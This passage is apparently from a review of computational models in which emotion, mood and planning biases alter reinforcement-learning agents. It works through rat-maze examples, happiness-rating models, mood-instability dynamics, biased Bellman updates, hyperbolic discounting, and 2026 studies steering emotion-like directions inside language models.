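|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Satisfied | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Satisfied | 42% | 82% |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 26% | 70% |

People did take their future appetite into account. Expecting to be hungry raised the share of unhealthy advance choices by about 33 percentage points on average. But being hungry at the time of choosing also raised it by about 19 points, even though it did not affect how hungry they would be a week later. Treating the two effects as weights in the projection-bias formula gives a $\lambda$ of a little over a third, but this estimate is rough because the difference between the effects was not statistically significant. The errors were about as large when hungry people chose for a time when they would be satisfied as when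 satisfied people chose for a time when they would be hungry.

The last column shows that among people who were satisfied on both occasions, the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26 to 70 per cent. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to the extra weight that people give to immediate pleasure, which is a bias in planning and not a change in hunger. The difference between a satisfied person's plan and what she picks when hungry therefore can't be attributed entirely to a failure to foresee hunger. Comparing advance choices with one another avoids this problem.

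The study is good evidence that people only partly foresee changes in appetite, even for something as familiar as an afternoon snack. However, it used time of day as a proxy for hunger, and people are probably also more tired in the late afternoon. Some participants felt they ought to stick to their first choice, which may have made the shift on the day look smaller than it was. None of these experiments tested anger, so the idea that angry people plan as if their anger will last is an extrapolation from hunger, curiosity and pain.

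### The proposal that emotions are reward functions

*Emotions = Reward Functions*, a post on an online forum, makes the more ambitious claim that emotions are the reward, rather than just modifying it. It argues that emotions and reward functions both evaluate how good a situation is, are necessary for an agent to act at all, and determine what the agent learns to value. The post suggests writing out each human emotion as a reward function, giving artificial agents different combinations, and seeing which ones produce human-like behaviour. Surprise, for instance, could be proportional to the error in the agent's prediction of what it will perceive next. The post also claims that people's first values come from the emotions of infancy, and that all later values ultimately rest on these.

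The proposal is testable, but the post reports no tests. Its main argument is that an agent without a reward function can't learn what to do. This shows that learning requires some kind of evaluation, but not that emotions provide it. Hunger and pain could provide it instead, and the post acknowledges that the brain has reward signals other than emotions.

According to the 2026 study, emotion need not be an extra reward and can instead regulate which of several goals has priority. A shift in priorities can be rewritten as an added reward term, so the two views differ less than they seem to. A stronger objection is that emotions do things that no reward function does. In the models surveyed by Moerland and colleagues, they also change how fast an agent learns, how far ahead it looks and how randomly it acts. Appraisal theorists would add that an emotion begins with an interpretation of events,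 such as who is to blame, and a reward function doesn't explain where that interpretation comes from.

The proposal also conflicts with the idea of a temporary change. If anger changes the reward for an hour, there must be a calmer reward that it changes. But if all values come from emotions, the calmer reward is also a product of emotion, and we need a further argument to treat it as what the person really wants.

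## Emotion and mood computed from learning signals

An emotion that changes an agent's reward can be computed from the agent's own learning. The temporal-difference error measures whether things have gone better or worse than the agent expected. Some modellers compute emotions from this error without letting them affect the agent's behaviour. Others combine many errors into a mood that affects what the agent learns or how it chooses.

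### Joy, distress, hope and fear

Take the rat that learns about the lever and its pellet worth 10. Its estimates start at 0, its learning rate is 0.5 and its discount factor is 0.9. If it turns right every time, its first four trips go like this:

| Trip | Estimate at the fork | Error on turning right | Estimate at the lever | Error on pressing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
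| 3 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 8.75 | 1.25 |

*Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning* (Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker, 2014) treats a positive error as joy, a negative error as distress, a positive estimate as hope and a negative estimate as fear. On this reading, the rat feels joy at its first pellet without having felt hope beforehand. Hope appears at the lever on the second trip and at the fork on the third, while joy at the lever halves each time.

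Their formula for joy has one more factor:

$$J=\bigl(r+V(s')-V(s)\bigr)\bigl(1-P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr)$$

$V$ is the estimated value of a state, and $P$ is the probability that the action leads to the state the agent has reached, so likely outcomes cause less joy. Jacobs and colleagues judge such formulas by whether a simulated agent in a maze shows emotional patterns known from psychology. The agent's joy and distress appeared before its hope and fear. Infants similarly show pleasure and distress in their first months, but usually don't show fear until seven or eight months. The agent's joy faded when the same reward was repeated (habituation), and its fear faded once the harm had stopped (extinction). More randomness in the task made joy and distress stronger.

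Most of these results follow almost directly from the formulas. Estimates start at 0 and only errors can change them, so hope can't come before joy. The factor $1-P$ strengthens emotions in random tasks by construction. Oddly, it also means that even the first pellet brings the rat no joy, because the lever always works and $P$ is therefore 1. This wouldn't hold if the agent had to learn $P$ from experience.

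Lower expectations should reduce hope and make joy more intense, but Jacobs and colleagues could not confirm this in their simulations. This may be because an agent with generally lower expectations also expects less of the state it has just reached, so the two changes largely cancel in the prediction error.

Treating the value estimate as hope causes another problem. Suppose walking along a slippery cliff is worth 10 if the agent gets across and −10 if it slips, which happens one time in ten. The walk is worth 8 on average, so the agent feels hope but no fear. Broekens, in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, reports that agents on such a cliff simulate hope and fear best if they predict their future temporal-difference errors. In this example, the errors are +2 for a safe crossing and −18 for a slip, so the agent also feels fear. The modeller still has to decide how to combine the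 predictions. If they are weighted by probability, hope and fear both equal 1.8, and they are always equal when the value estimates are accurate. An agent that considers only the worst outcome would feel more fear.

Broekens also asks whether joy is the temporal-difference error. Both depend on expectation and wear off with repetition, as when someone hears the same joke again. Dopamine activity correlates with both these errors and euphoria. These similarities don't prove that joy and the error are the same, so he proposes benchmark tasks in which researchers state in advance which emotion should appear and when, and must accept a negative result if it doesn't.

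A signal of this kind predicts what an agent would express or report, but not what it would choose, because adding a display of joy to a rat does not change the trips it takes.

### Happiness that is not reward

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, drop the factor $1-P$ because it depends on the true environment, which the agent may not know. They define happiness as the plain temporal-difference error:

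$$\text{happiness}=r+\gamma\hat V(s')-\hat V(s)$$

$\hat V$ is the agent's own estimate, right or wrong. They reserve the word "pleasure" for the reward $r$.

Their formal reason for separating the two is that adding a constant $d$ to every reward doesn't change which actions are best. If happiness were reward, this change would make the agent happier at every step. Under their definition it makes no difference once the agent has adjusted. In a task that never ends, every value rises by $d/(1-\gamma)$, and the additions cancel:

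$$d+\gamma\,\frac{d}{1-\gamma}-\frac{d}{1-\gamma}=0$$

However, multiplying every reward by 3 triples the happiness. Only the sign of the happiness value is meaningful, so the definition can't be used to tell which of two agents is happier.

For example, suppose Mary gets a free drink on a budget flight and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a positive "payout", meaning more immediate reward than she expected. The announcement is bad news about future rewards and far outweighs the drink, so she is unhappy even while enjoying it. If she had boarded convinced that the plane would crash, the announcement would have barely changed her expectations, and the drink would have left her slightly happy.

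Daswani and Leike trace all happiness to luck or to pessimism, by which they mean expecting less than the environment offers. An agent with accurate expectations can't be pessimistic, and its good and bad luck average out, so its expected happiness is 0. They connect this with the hedonic treadmill, the observation that people tend to return to their usual level of happiness after events such as a lottery win or a serious accident. The definition doesn't explain why that usual level differs between people.

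An agent's learning method also affects its happiness. The rat has cheese worth 7 on its left and the lever worth 9 on its right, and it turns right 88 per cent of the time. If it compares each outcome with the best possible value, 9, a right turn gives an error of 0 and a left turn −2, for an average of −0.24. If it compares outcomes with the average of its actual policy, 8.76, its errors average 0. Daswani and Leike prove more generally that an agent can't have positive expected happiness if it has learned the value of perfect behaviour but behaves otherwise.

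Lower expectations don't reliably make an agent happier either. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take a reward of −1 to move to a state that gives 2 at every step. An agent that underestimates the value of moving never moves, and its happiness stays at 0. One that slightly overestimates it has a single unhappy step and then many happy ones, until its expectations catch up with its rewards.

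### A signal of how much the agent is learning

The direction of the error matters for happiness, but a person teaching a robot may only want to know whether it is learning, so Hilpert and colleagues use the absolute error in their Insight signal. They average it over several steps to give people time to notice each surprise. Before designing the signal, they reviewed 816 statements by people who had watched robots learn, and found that observers often took exploration for random movement.

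The grid-world results, averaged over five runs of 300 episodes, support the basic idea. The signal had high peaks during the first 2,400 steps, before the rate of reward visibly rose. A teacher who saw those peaks would have had some reason to continue teaching.

But a large absolute error doesn't always mean that an agent is learning. Suppose the rat's lever delivers a pellet worth 10 on half the presses. A rat that knows this expects 5, so every press gives an error of +5 or −5, and the average absolute error stays at 5. Rewards in the grid world were fixed, so this problem couldn't appear in the test.

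### Predicting people's happiness ratings

People can report how they feel, which allows a more direct test. In 2014 Robb Rutledge and others introduced a model of happiness during gambling that many studies now use. *Stronger coupling of emotional instability with reward processing in borderline personality disorder* describes a version of the gambling task with 150 choices, each between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. After every two or three choices, players rate their happiness from 1 to 100.

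*Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* gives the model as

$$\text{Happiness}_t=w_0+w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\phi^{\,t-j}CR_j+w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\phi^{\,t-j}EV_j+w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\phi^{\,t-j}RPE_j$$

$CR$ is a sure reward the player chose, $EV$ is the average payoff of a gamble the player chose, and $RPE$ is the reward prediction error, the outcome minus that average. The forgetting factor $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives recent events more weight. The baseline $w_0$ is the player's usual level of happiness; Daswani and Leike's definition has no such term.

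Suppose $w_0$ is 50, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are 1, $w_3$ is 2 and $\phi$ is 0.6. A player who gets 0 in a gamble between 10 and 0 has an expected value of 5 and an error of −5, so her happiness is $50+5-10=45$. If she gets the same outcome of 0 in a gamble between 0 and −10, the expected value is −5 and the error is +5, so her happiness is 55. If nothing is at stake on the next trial, her happiness moves back towards 50, to 47 in the first case and 53 in the second.

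*A link between age, affect, and predictions?* summarises evidence that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine signals, also predicted happiness in this kind of task, and that a drug that raised dopamine levels made prediction errors affect happiness more strongly.

Daswani and Leike tested their definition on data from a smartphone version with 18,420 participants, each of whom made 30 choices. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.60 for Rutledge's model and 0.59 for a model in which happiness is accumulated reward. They call the result inconclusive. Expected rewards in the game were close to 0, so rewards and errors were almost the same.

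Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a learning task in which the size of a reward gave no information about its probability. People's choices depended on both size and probability. Their happiness followed prediction errors about the probability of winning, which they needed for learning, but was not sensitive to errors that came from the size of the prize. This counts against equating happiness with reward or with the plain temporal-difference error, under which an unexpected prize of 80 would bring more happiness than an equally unexpected prize of 20.

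Other people's outcomes also affect happiness. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* reports two studies in which a player's own reward on the current trial explained 16 and 20 per cent of the variation in happiness, and a partner's reward 5 and 6 per cent. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that unequal outcomes reduced average happiness whether the player was ahead or behind. How strongly each kind of inequality affected a person's happiness also predicted how generously they divided money with someone else in a separate game. The happiness equation contains no link from feelings to choices, but its fitted weights can evidently still help predict behaviour in other tasks.

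### When mood changes how rewards look

Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, add such a link. In their model, a person in a good mood perceives a reward as larger than it is, and learns from the perceived reward:

$$\tilde r=r\,f^{\,m},\qquad \delta=\tilde r-V,\qquad V\leftarrow V+\alpha\delta$$

$$h\leftarrow h+\eta(\delta-h),\qquad m=\tanh(h)$$

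Here $h$ is a running average of recent errors, $\eta$ sets how fast that average changes, and tanh maps $h$ to a mood $m$ between −1 and 1. If $f$ is 1, mood has no effect on how rewards are perceived. If $f$ is above 1, good moods magnify rewards and bad moods shrink them. An $f$ below 1 does the reverse, which dampens the mood.

Suppose the rat has come to expect a pellet worth 10 and is in a neutral mood. One lucky pellet is worth 12, and every later one is worth 10 again. Let $f=1.2$, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\eta=0.5$:

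| Trial | Real reward | Perceived reward | Expected | Error | Mood afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12.0 | 10.0 | +2.0 | +0.76 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 10.4 | +1.1 | +0.78 |
| 5 | 10 | 11.3 | 10.9 | +0.4 | +0.54 |
| 9 | 10 | 9.1 | 10.7 | −1.6 | −0.79 |
| 11 | 10 | 8.5 | 10.0 | −1.5 | −0.90 |
| 21 | 10 | 11.7 | 9.9 | +1.8 | +0.92 |

The good mood makes ordinary pellets seem better than they are, which prolongs the mood and inflates the rat's expectations. Eventually the pellets fall short of those expectations, and the disappointment turns the mood bad. The bad mood then makes the pellets seem worse, until the rat expects so little that the same pellets are a pleasant surprise. The rat's mood swings between high and low although its reward has not changed since the second trial. With $f=1.05$, the mood dips to about −0.27 after the initial joy and then returns to 0.

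The boundary between the two cases follows from the equations. Let the reward be constant, and consider small deviations from the steady state, in which $V=r$ and $h=0$. Write $v$ for $V-r$ and $k$ for $r\ln f$. When $h$ is small, the error is about $kh-v$, so one trial changes the deviations to

$$v'=(1-\alpha)v+\alpha k h,\qquad h'=-\eta v+(1-\eta+\eta k)h$$

Deviations grow if the determinant of these two equations, $(1-\alpha)(1-\eta)+\eta k$, is greater than 1, and die out if it is smaller. The loop therefore escalates when

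$$r\ln f>1+\frac{\alpha}{\eta}-\alpha$$

For the rat, the right-hand side is 1.2. The left-hand side is 1.82 when $f=1.2$ and 0.49 when $f=1.05$. A mood that changes more slowly is more stable. With $\eta=0.1$, the right-hand side rises to 2.8, and even $f=1.2$ no longer causes lasting swings. The tanh function stops the swings from growing without limit. The reward $r$ also appears in the condition, so the model's stability depends on the units of reward, and nobody knows what units the brain uses.

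In Eldar and Niv's experiment, people played one set of slot machines before a wheel-of-fortune draw and another set after it. The draw put them in a better or worse mood. Among people who described their moods as unstable, those who won the draw preferred the machines they played afterwards, and those who lost preferred the machines they played before. This fits an $f$ above 1. A single draw can show that mood affects how people value rewards, but not that the loop continues for weeks, so the evidence for mood swings themselves comes from simulation.

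A mood of this kind can affect choices after it has passed. The slot-machine player has stored a distorted value, and she keeps it when her mood returns to neutral, until further play corrects it. An agent that plans from its current reward, by contrast, goes back to its old choices when a temporary change to the reward ends.

### What mood could be useful for

A mechanism that distorts rewards may help when many things improve or decline together. Eldar, Rutledge, Dolan and Niv (2016) propose in *Mood as Representation of Momentum* that mood tracks the overall trend of recent outcomes. In spring, for example, an animal that finds more fruit than expected on several trees can reasonably expect more on the others. Without mood, it would have to learn this separately for every tree.

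Mood can also reduce the delay in learning about a single tree. Suppose the tree's fruit increases by 1 each day and the animal has a learning rate of 0.5. Its estimate eventually rises by 1 a day too, which requires an error of 2, so the animal expects 2 less than it finds. If a good mood adds half the average error to the perceived reward, the perceived error is still 2, but mood accounts for 1 of that, so the animal expects only 1 less than it finds. When the fruit stops increasing, the same mood makes the animal expect too much for a while.

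Bennett, Davidson and Niv (2022), in *A model of mood as integrated advantage*, start from the agent's actions. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in that state, and mood is a running average of advantages:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s),\qquad m\leftarrow m+\eta\bigl(A(s,a)-m\bigr)$$

If the estimates are accurate, the temporal-difference error after an action equals the action's advantage on average, with random variation due to luck, so the older models are closely related to this one. The new version makes it easier to explain why mood depends on what a person usually does. For the rat that turns right 88 per cent of the time, the fork is worth 8.76 and a left turn has an advantage of −1.76. For a rat that turns left nine times in ten, the fork is worth 7.2 and the same left turn has an advantage of only −0.2. A mistake therefore hurts more if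 it is out of character. Hearing that a rejected option would have brought a high reward also hurts, because it raises the value of the situation and so lowers the advantage of the person's choice.

In this account, "momentum" instead refers to a common method of training neural networks that adds part of the previous adjustments to each new one. This smooths out noise and speeds up movement in a consistent direction. Bennett and colleagues argue that mood lets an animal approximate this method when it adjusts its policy. That could help even if the world has no seasonal trend.

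The accounts differ most clearly over windfalls. A wheel of fortune gives the player no choice, so no action has an advantage, but winning still improves people's moods. Bennett and colleagues' model can explain this if people estimate advantage from surprise and credit their own actions for lucky outcomes. The model then becomes harder to distinguish from one that treats mood as a running average of prediction errors.

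### Emotion as a setting for learning and choice

Mood can also act on the learning procedure itself. The psychologists John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that animals learn faster about cues whose consequences have recently surprised them. A simple version keeps the learning rate at a running average of absolute errors:

$$\alpha\leftarrow(1-\eta)\alpha+\eta\lvert\delta\rvert$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\eta$ is 0.5 and the learning rate has fallen to 0.1, the sudden loss of a reward worth 1 raises the learning rate to 0.55. The quantity is almost the same as Insight, but it is used here to control learning rather than to inform an onlooker.

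Mood can also guide exploration. Broekens mentions several groups whose agents use a mood-like signal to control how randomly they choose, and who found that this improved the agents' search in some tasks. Suppose an experimenter swaps the two branches of the rat's maze after the rat has learned that one is worth 9 and the other 2. At β = 1, the rat tries the branch it learned was worse once in about 1,100 trials. If a run of poor results lowers β to 0.25, it tries that branch about 15 per cent of the time and discovers the change much sooner. Broekens warns, however, that small differences between scenarios can have major effects on the results.

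He also suggests adding a positive or negative bias to the temporal-difference error, to test whether good moods encourage exploration and slightly bad moods encourage careful exploitation of what the agent knows. In a simple one-step task, the biases would have the opposite effect. Suppose the rat knows that one option is worth 5 and guesses that an untried one is worth 5.5. A bias of +1 on every update raises the known option's value to 6, so the rat stays with it, while a bias of −1 lowers it to 4, so the rat tries the other one. The prediction might hold in longer tasks, where a bonus on every step would reward wandering, but the agent would then be wandering to collect the bonus rather than to look for information.

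Mood can change attitudes to risk through learning as well. Take a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with even odds, and let the agent learn at rate $\alpha_+$ from good surprises and $\alpha_-$ from bad ones. Its estimate settles, on average, where the two pulls are equal:

$$\alpha_+(10-V)=\alpha_-V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{10\,\alpha_+}{\alpha_++\alpha_-}$$

If the agent learns equally fast from disappointments and pleasant surprises, it values the gamble at 5. If a bad mood makes it learn three times as fast from disappointments, its estimate falls to 2.5, and it prefers a sure 3 to the gamble. If a good mood makes it learn three times as fast from pleasant surprises, its estimate rises to 7.5, and it chooses the gamble over a sure 7.

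These designs all affect performance over many trials, whereas Broekens points out that fear acts immediately, for example by making an animal freeze and gather information before moving. Freezing is useful only if the environment can change in the meantime. An experiment in a maze where nothing changes until the agent acts would therefore find no benefit in freezing.

### Emotion-like states in language models

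Researchers have also set emotion-like states inside language models and measured the effect on behaviour, including in several 2026 studies. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each layer of such a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, converts this list into features, only a few of which are active at a time. For valence, arousal and dominance separately, Sun and colleagues gave the model pairs of prompts with the same task but different emotional labels, and kept the features whose activity differed most consistently.

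They then gave the model ordinary tasks and pushed the hidden state at layer 17 in the corresponding directions $d_i$:

$$\tilde h=h+c\sum_i\frac{e_i}{e_{\max}}\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

The settings $e_i$ run from −10 to 10, with 0 as neutral, and $c$ is an overall strength. The formula scales each push to the length of the hidden state, so that the same setting has a comparable force in different tasks. For safety they measured harmful, biased or invented answers, and for agents they used a system that plans, checks its plans and carries them out. The largest improvements over neutral were:

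| Dimension | Fall in safety risk | Rise in agent success |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 52.7% (at −3) | 16.0% (at −3) |
| Arousal | 21.7% (at −3) | 16.7% (at +3) |
| Dominance | 68.3% (at +6) | 28.0% (at +3) |

The agent also revised its plans 37.6 per cent less often at positive dominance settings than at negative ones. These are relative changes, so a 28 per cent rise could mean a move from 25 to 32 per cent success. Choosing the best of several settings after seeing the results also makes the gains look larger than they would be on new tasks. At high dominance, the model often replied that it could not answer, which is an easy way to be safe.

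Extreme settings usually reduced performance, which Sun and colleagues compare with the finding that people do worse when they are too aroused. To test whether any large intervention would damage the model, they replaced the selected features with random ones in a test of logical reasoning. Along the valence dimension, the gap between the best and worst accuracy fell from 34.1 to 3.4 per cent of the average. The selected features therefore matter, but random features may have little to do with the task. A fairer comparison would use features with an equally clear meaning but no emotional content, such as formality or confidence.

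It is also uncertain whether such a push produces the intended emotion. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen2.5 models labelled their current emotional state as one of six emotions or "neutral". The researchers steered one layer at a time, 88 in all, and counted the layers where the intended label ranked first. At the best strength for each emotion, this happened in 29 layers each for anger and happiness, 19 for sadness, 7 each for fear and disgust, and 6 for surprise. At the weakest strength, anger ranked first in 20 layers and fear in none. The method can evidently make a model choose some emotion words, but success depends heavily on the layer and the emotion.

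The size of the change in a model's internal activation does not indicate the strength of an emotion either. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that all nine models steered responded in the expected direction. At similar steering strengths, steering towards "happy" changed the measured activation by 16 in one Llama model and by 7,591 in a Gemma model. Much of this difference comes from how the models arrange their internal representations, not from how strongly they represent emotion.

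"Emotion" in these experiments therefore means a direction in the hidden state that corresponds to emotional labels in text and affects what the model does. The experimenters choose the setting and keep it fixed. The rat's mood, by contrast, arises from its own successes and failures and fades as its expectations adjust. None of the steering experiments tests whether a language model has a state that works like this.

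In *Sentipolis*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) build such dynamics outside the model. Each of 25 simulated people has values for pleasure, arousal and dominance that change with conversations and halve every two hours. If an argument lowers pleasure to −0.8 and nothing else happens, pleasure is at −0.1 six hours later. The system converts the values into a description of the person's emotion and adds it to the prompt. Other language models, acting as judges, gave the simulated people about twice the score for emotional continuity and about 30 per cent more for communication. The gain in continuity is unsurprising, since the prompt states how the person feels. Empathy improved with two of the underlying models but fell by 5.6 per cent with a third, which may have attended too much to its own character's feelings. Fu and colleagues do not claim that the language model itself has emotions.

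## Systematic errors of planning and belief

Some errors stay the same whatever mood a person is in. Someone who has put off the dentist for years, for example, may have wanted healthy teeth all along. Modellers can represent this by keeping the reward function unchanged and building the error into the planner. The error then recurs whenever the same situation does, so it doesn't average out.

### Altering the Bellman update

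A perfect planner that knows its environment can find the best policy by repeating a calculation called the Bellman update:

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr)$$

Each pass gives every state the value of its best action, using the values from the pass before. All the rat's values start at 0. After one pass the lever is worth 10 and the fork only 2, because the crumb is the only food within one step of the fork. After two passes the fork is worth $0.9\times10=9$, and further passes change nothing.

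Chan and colleagues create irrational planners by changing one part of this formula at a time. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality, while the other changes produce errors in a consistent direction. They took the biases from psychology but did not fit the formulas to anyone's behaviour, so their catalogue describes what each bias would do but not how strong it is in real people.

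Two of the alterations distort the transition probabilities. People often overestimate their control over chance events, and Chan and colleagues model this illusion of control by raising each probability to a power $n$ and rescaling:

$$T_n(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{T(s'\mid s,a)^n}{\sum_{s''}T(s''\mid s,a)^n}$$

At $n=1$ the agent is accurate. As $n$ grows, it becomes certain that each action will have its most likely result, and at $n=0$ it treats all possible results as equally likely. An optimist or pessimist distorts the probabilities according to how good each result is:

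$$T_\omega(s'\mid s,a)\propto T(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{\omega(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s'))}$$

The agent is certain of the best possible result when $\omega$ is very large, and of the worst when $\omega$ is very negative. This is the same rule as the habitual rat's choice rule, except that the true probabilities are the default and chance determines the outcome.

Suppose the rat's right-hand branch now leads straight to a pellet worth 10 on 70 per cent of trials and to a shock worth −10 on the rest. The left-hand branch leads to a piece of cheese worth 5.

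| Planner | Chance it gives the pellet | Value of turning right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 70% | 4.0 | Left |
| Illusion of control, $n=2$ | 84% | 6.9 | Right |
| Optimist, $\omega=0.1$ | 95% | 8.9 | Right |
| Pessimist, $\omega=-0.1$ | 24% | −5.2 | Left |

The optimist and the rat with an illusion of control make the same choice here, but they choose differently when the pellet is unlikely. If it comes on only 30 per cent of trials, the optimist estimates its chance at 76 per cent and still turns right, while the other rat estimates it at 16 per cent and turns left.

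Chan and colleagues give the example of a simulated sheet of ice, where a move goes sideways one time in five and falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10. In some squares next to a hole, the best policy is to step away from it, wherever the rewards are. An optimistic agent with $\omega = 3.16$ heads for the larger reward instead and risks falling in. At that setting, each extra point of value multiplies the odds the agent assigns to an outcome by about 24.

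### Distorted rewards and peaks

Another alteration changes how large each reward feels. It is based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses:

$$f_c(r)=\begin{cases}\log(1+r) & r\ge 0\\ -c\,\log(1+|r|) & r<0\end{cases}$$

The constant $c$ is the agent's loss aversion. When it is very large, the agent cares almost only about avoiding losses, and when it is near 0, almost only about gains. A coin toss that wins 10 or loses 5 is worth 2.5 on average, but with $c=2$ the win feels like 2.4 and the loss like −3.6, so the agent turns it down. The logarithm also makes the agent insensitive to scale, so a reward of 100 feels less than twice as large as a reward of 10.

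Chan and colleagues point out that such an agent behaves exactly like a perfect planner whose reward is $f_c(r)$. Loss aversion is therefore an error only if $r$, rather than the felt value, measures how good the outcome is for the agent. Someone who suffers more from losing 5 than she enjoys winning 10 makes no mistake by refusing the bet.

People also tend to neglect how long an experience lasts and to judge it by its most intense moment. Chan and colleagues model this by changing how the update combines the present reward with the future:

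$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max\bigl\{r,\;(1-\alpha)\,r+\alpha V(s')\bigr\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the future, not a learning rate. At $\alpha=0$ the agent takes the largest immediate reward, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it maximises the expected peak of the whole path. An agent with $\alpha$ near 1 prefers a single reward of 6 to three rewards of 5 in a row. It would also accept any penalty on the way to the 6, since penalties don't change the peak. The formula therefore models the pull of a thrill better than dread, which should depend on the worst moment.

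### Short horizons and steep discounts

The remaining alterations concern time. In the first example, a low discount factor made the rat turn left at the fork. Chan and colleagues also model short-sightedness by stopping after $h$ passes of the Bellman update, so the agent gives full weight to rewards within $h$ steps and none to later ones. With $h=1$, the rat considers only the crumb. A rat with a $\gamma$ of 0.1 turns right once the pellet is worth more than 20, whereas a rat with $h=1$ turns left however large the pellet is.

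In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars, whatever her preferences. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless she cared a great deal about speed. In that case she overtook the car in front by going off the road.

Psychologists have also found that people discount heavily over the near future and only lightly over the distant future. This is hyperbolic discounting, and Chan and colleagues borrow an update for it from Alexander and Brown:

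$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\frac{r+V(s')}{1+kV(s')}$$

At $k=0$ the agent doesn't discount. Repeating the update for a single reward $r$ that is $d$ steps away gives a value of $r/(1+krd)$. At $k=0.1$, a pellet worth 10 falls to 5 after one step and 3.3 after two, so the curve flattens out. But the value can never exceed $1/(kd)$, so an agent with this $k$ would take a crumb worth 2 now over a reward of any size five steps away.

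Hyperbolic discounting is best known for making people reverse their preferences as a reward comes closer, but this update can't produce these reversals. The reciprocal of the value of a reward $r$ at delay $d$ is $1/r+kd$, so an extra delay adds the same amount to the reciprocals for both rewards and leaves their order unchanged. A model of reversals has to track how far ahead the agent is looking.

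### Agents that change their minds

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, multiply a reward that is $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$. Suppose $k=1$ and a step is a day. Then \$100 today beats \$110 tomorrow, which is worth only \$55. If both offers come 30 days later, they are worth \$3.23 and \$3.44, and the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. She will change her mind once the \$100 is less than nine days away. This reversal couldn't happen with an ordinary discount factor, because one day's delay would always shrink a reward by the same proportion.

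What such a person does also depends on whether she sees the reversal coming. Evans and colleagues compute the value of an action $d$ steps ahead as

$$Q_d(s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{d+1}(s',a')\bigr]$$

and have the agent choose by the Boltzmann formula. When the time comes to act, $d$ is always 0. A naive agent predicts its next action $a'$ from $Q_{d+1}$, as if it would still see things from today's distance. A sophisticated agent predicts $a'$ from $Q_0$, which is what it will really use.

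In their example, Alice and Beth are looking for lunch, and both prefer a vegetarian café to a chain of doughnut shops. The shortest way to the café passes a doughnut shop. Alice takes it, gives in to temptation when she reaches the shop, and eats a doughnut. Beth takes a longer route and reaches the café. Another branch of the chain is slightly closer to the start than the one Alice stops at, so a perfect planner who wanted a doughnut would have gone there, and one who wanted the café would have kept walking.

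To put numbers on this, let $k=1$, let the café be worth 10 and a doughnut 4, and ignore the noise:

| Plan | Steps | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Café by the short route | 5 | 1.67 |
| Café by the long route | 6 | 1.43 |
| Closer doughnut shop | 2 | 1.33 |
| Doughnut shop on the short route | 3 | 1.00 |

Alice is naive, so she sets out on the short route. One step before the doughnut shop, she prefers the café by 2.5 to 2. At the door, she prefers the doughnut by 4 to 3.3, because the café is still two steps away. Beth is sophisticated and knows that the short route will end in a doughnut, which makes that route worth 1.00, so she chooses the long one. Neither woman's hunger or mood has to change along the way, unlike that of the shopper who bought snacks for the next day.

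As a sophisticated agent, Beth takes the long route to the café only if the café's value falls in a narrow range, roughly 9.3 to 12. If the café were worth 9, the long route would be worth 1.29, and she would go straight to the closer doughnut shop. If it were worth more than 12, she could take the short route and trust herself to walk past the doughnut shop on the way.

### False beliefs, and how people explain what they see

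A person may also take a strange route because she is wrong about the world. Evans and colleagues give the agent a probability distribution over possible states, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each observation. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected value under these beliefs. Beth's long route passes a closed noodle shop. Perhaps she wanted noodles, thought the shop was open, and settled for the café when she found it closed. She corrects this kind of false belief as soon as she sees the sign on the door, whereas Chan and colleagues' optimistic agent keeps distorting the odds however many times it falls into the hole.

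Since one route can have several explanations, Evans and colleagues' observer jointly estimates the person's rewards, beliefs, discount rate and noise, and whether she is naive or sophisticated. They compared its inferences with those of people who saw the same maps.

In one experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the café before. They rated four explanations of either Alice's or Beth's route, and rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. In another experiment, 71 people saw one of the routes without this background and explained it in their own words. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences (she may just like the second doughnut shop better) more often than temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation accounts for these routes only if the values fall in a narrow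 range.

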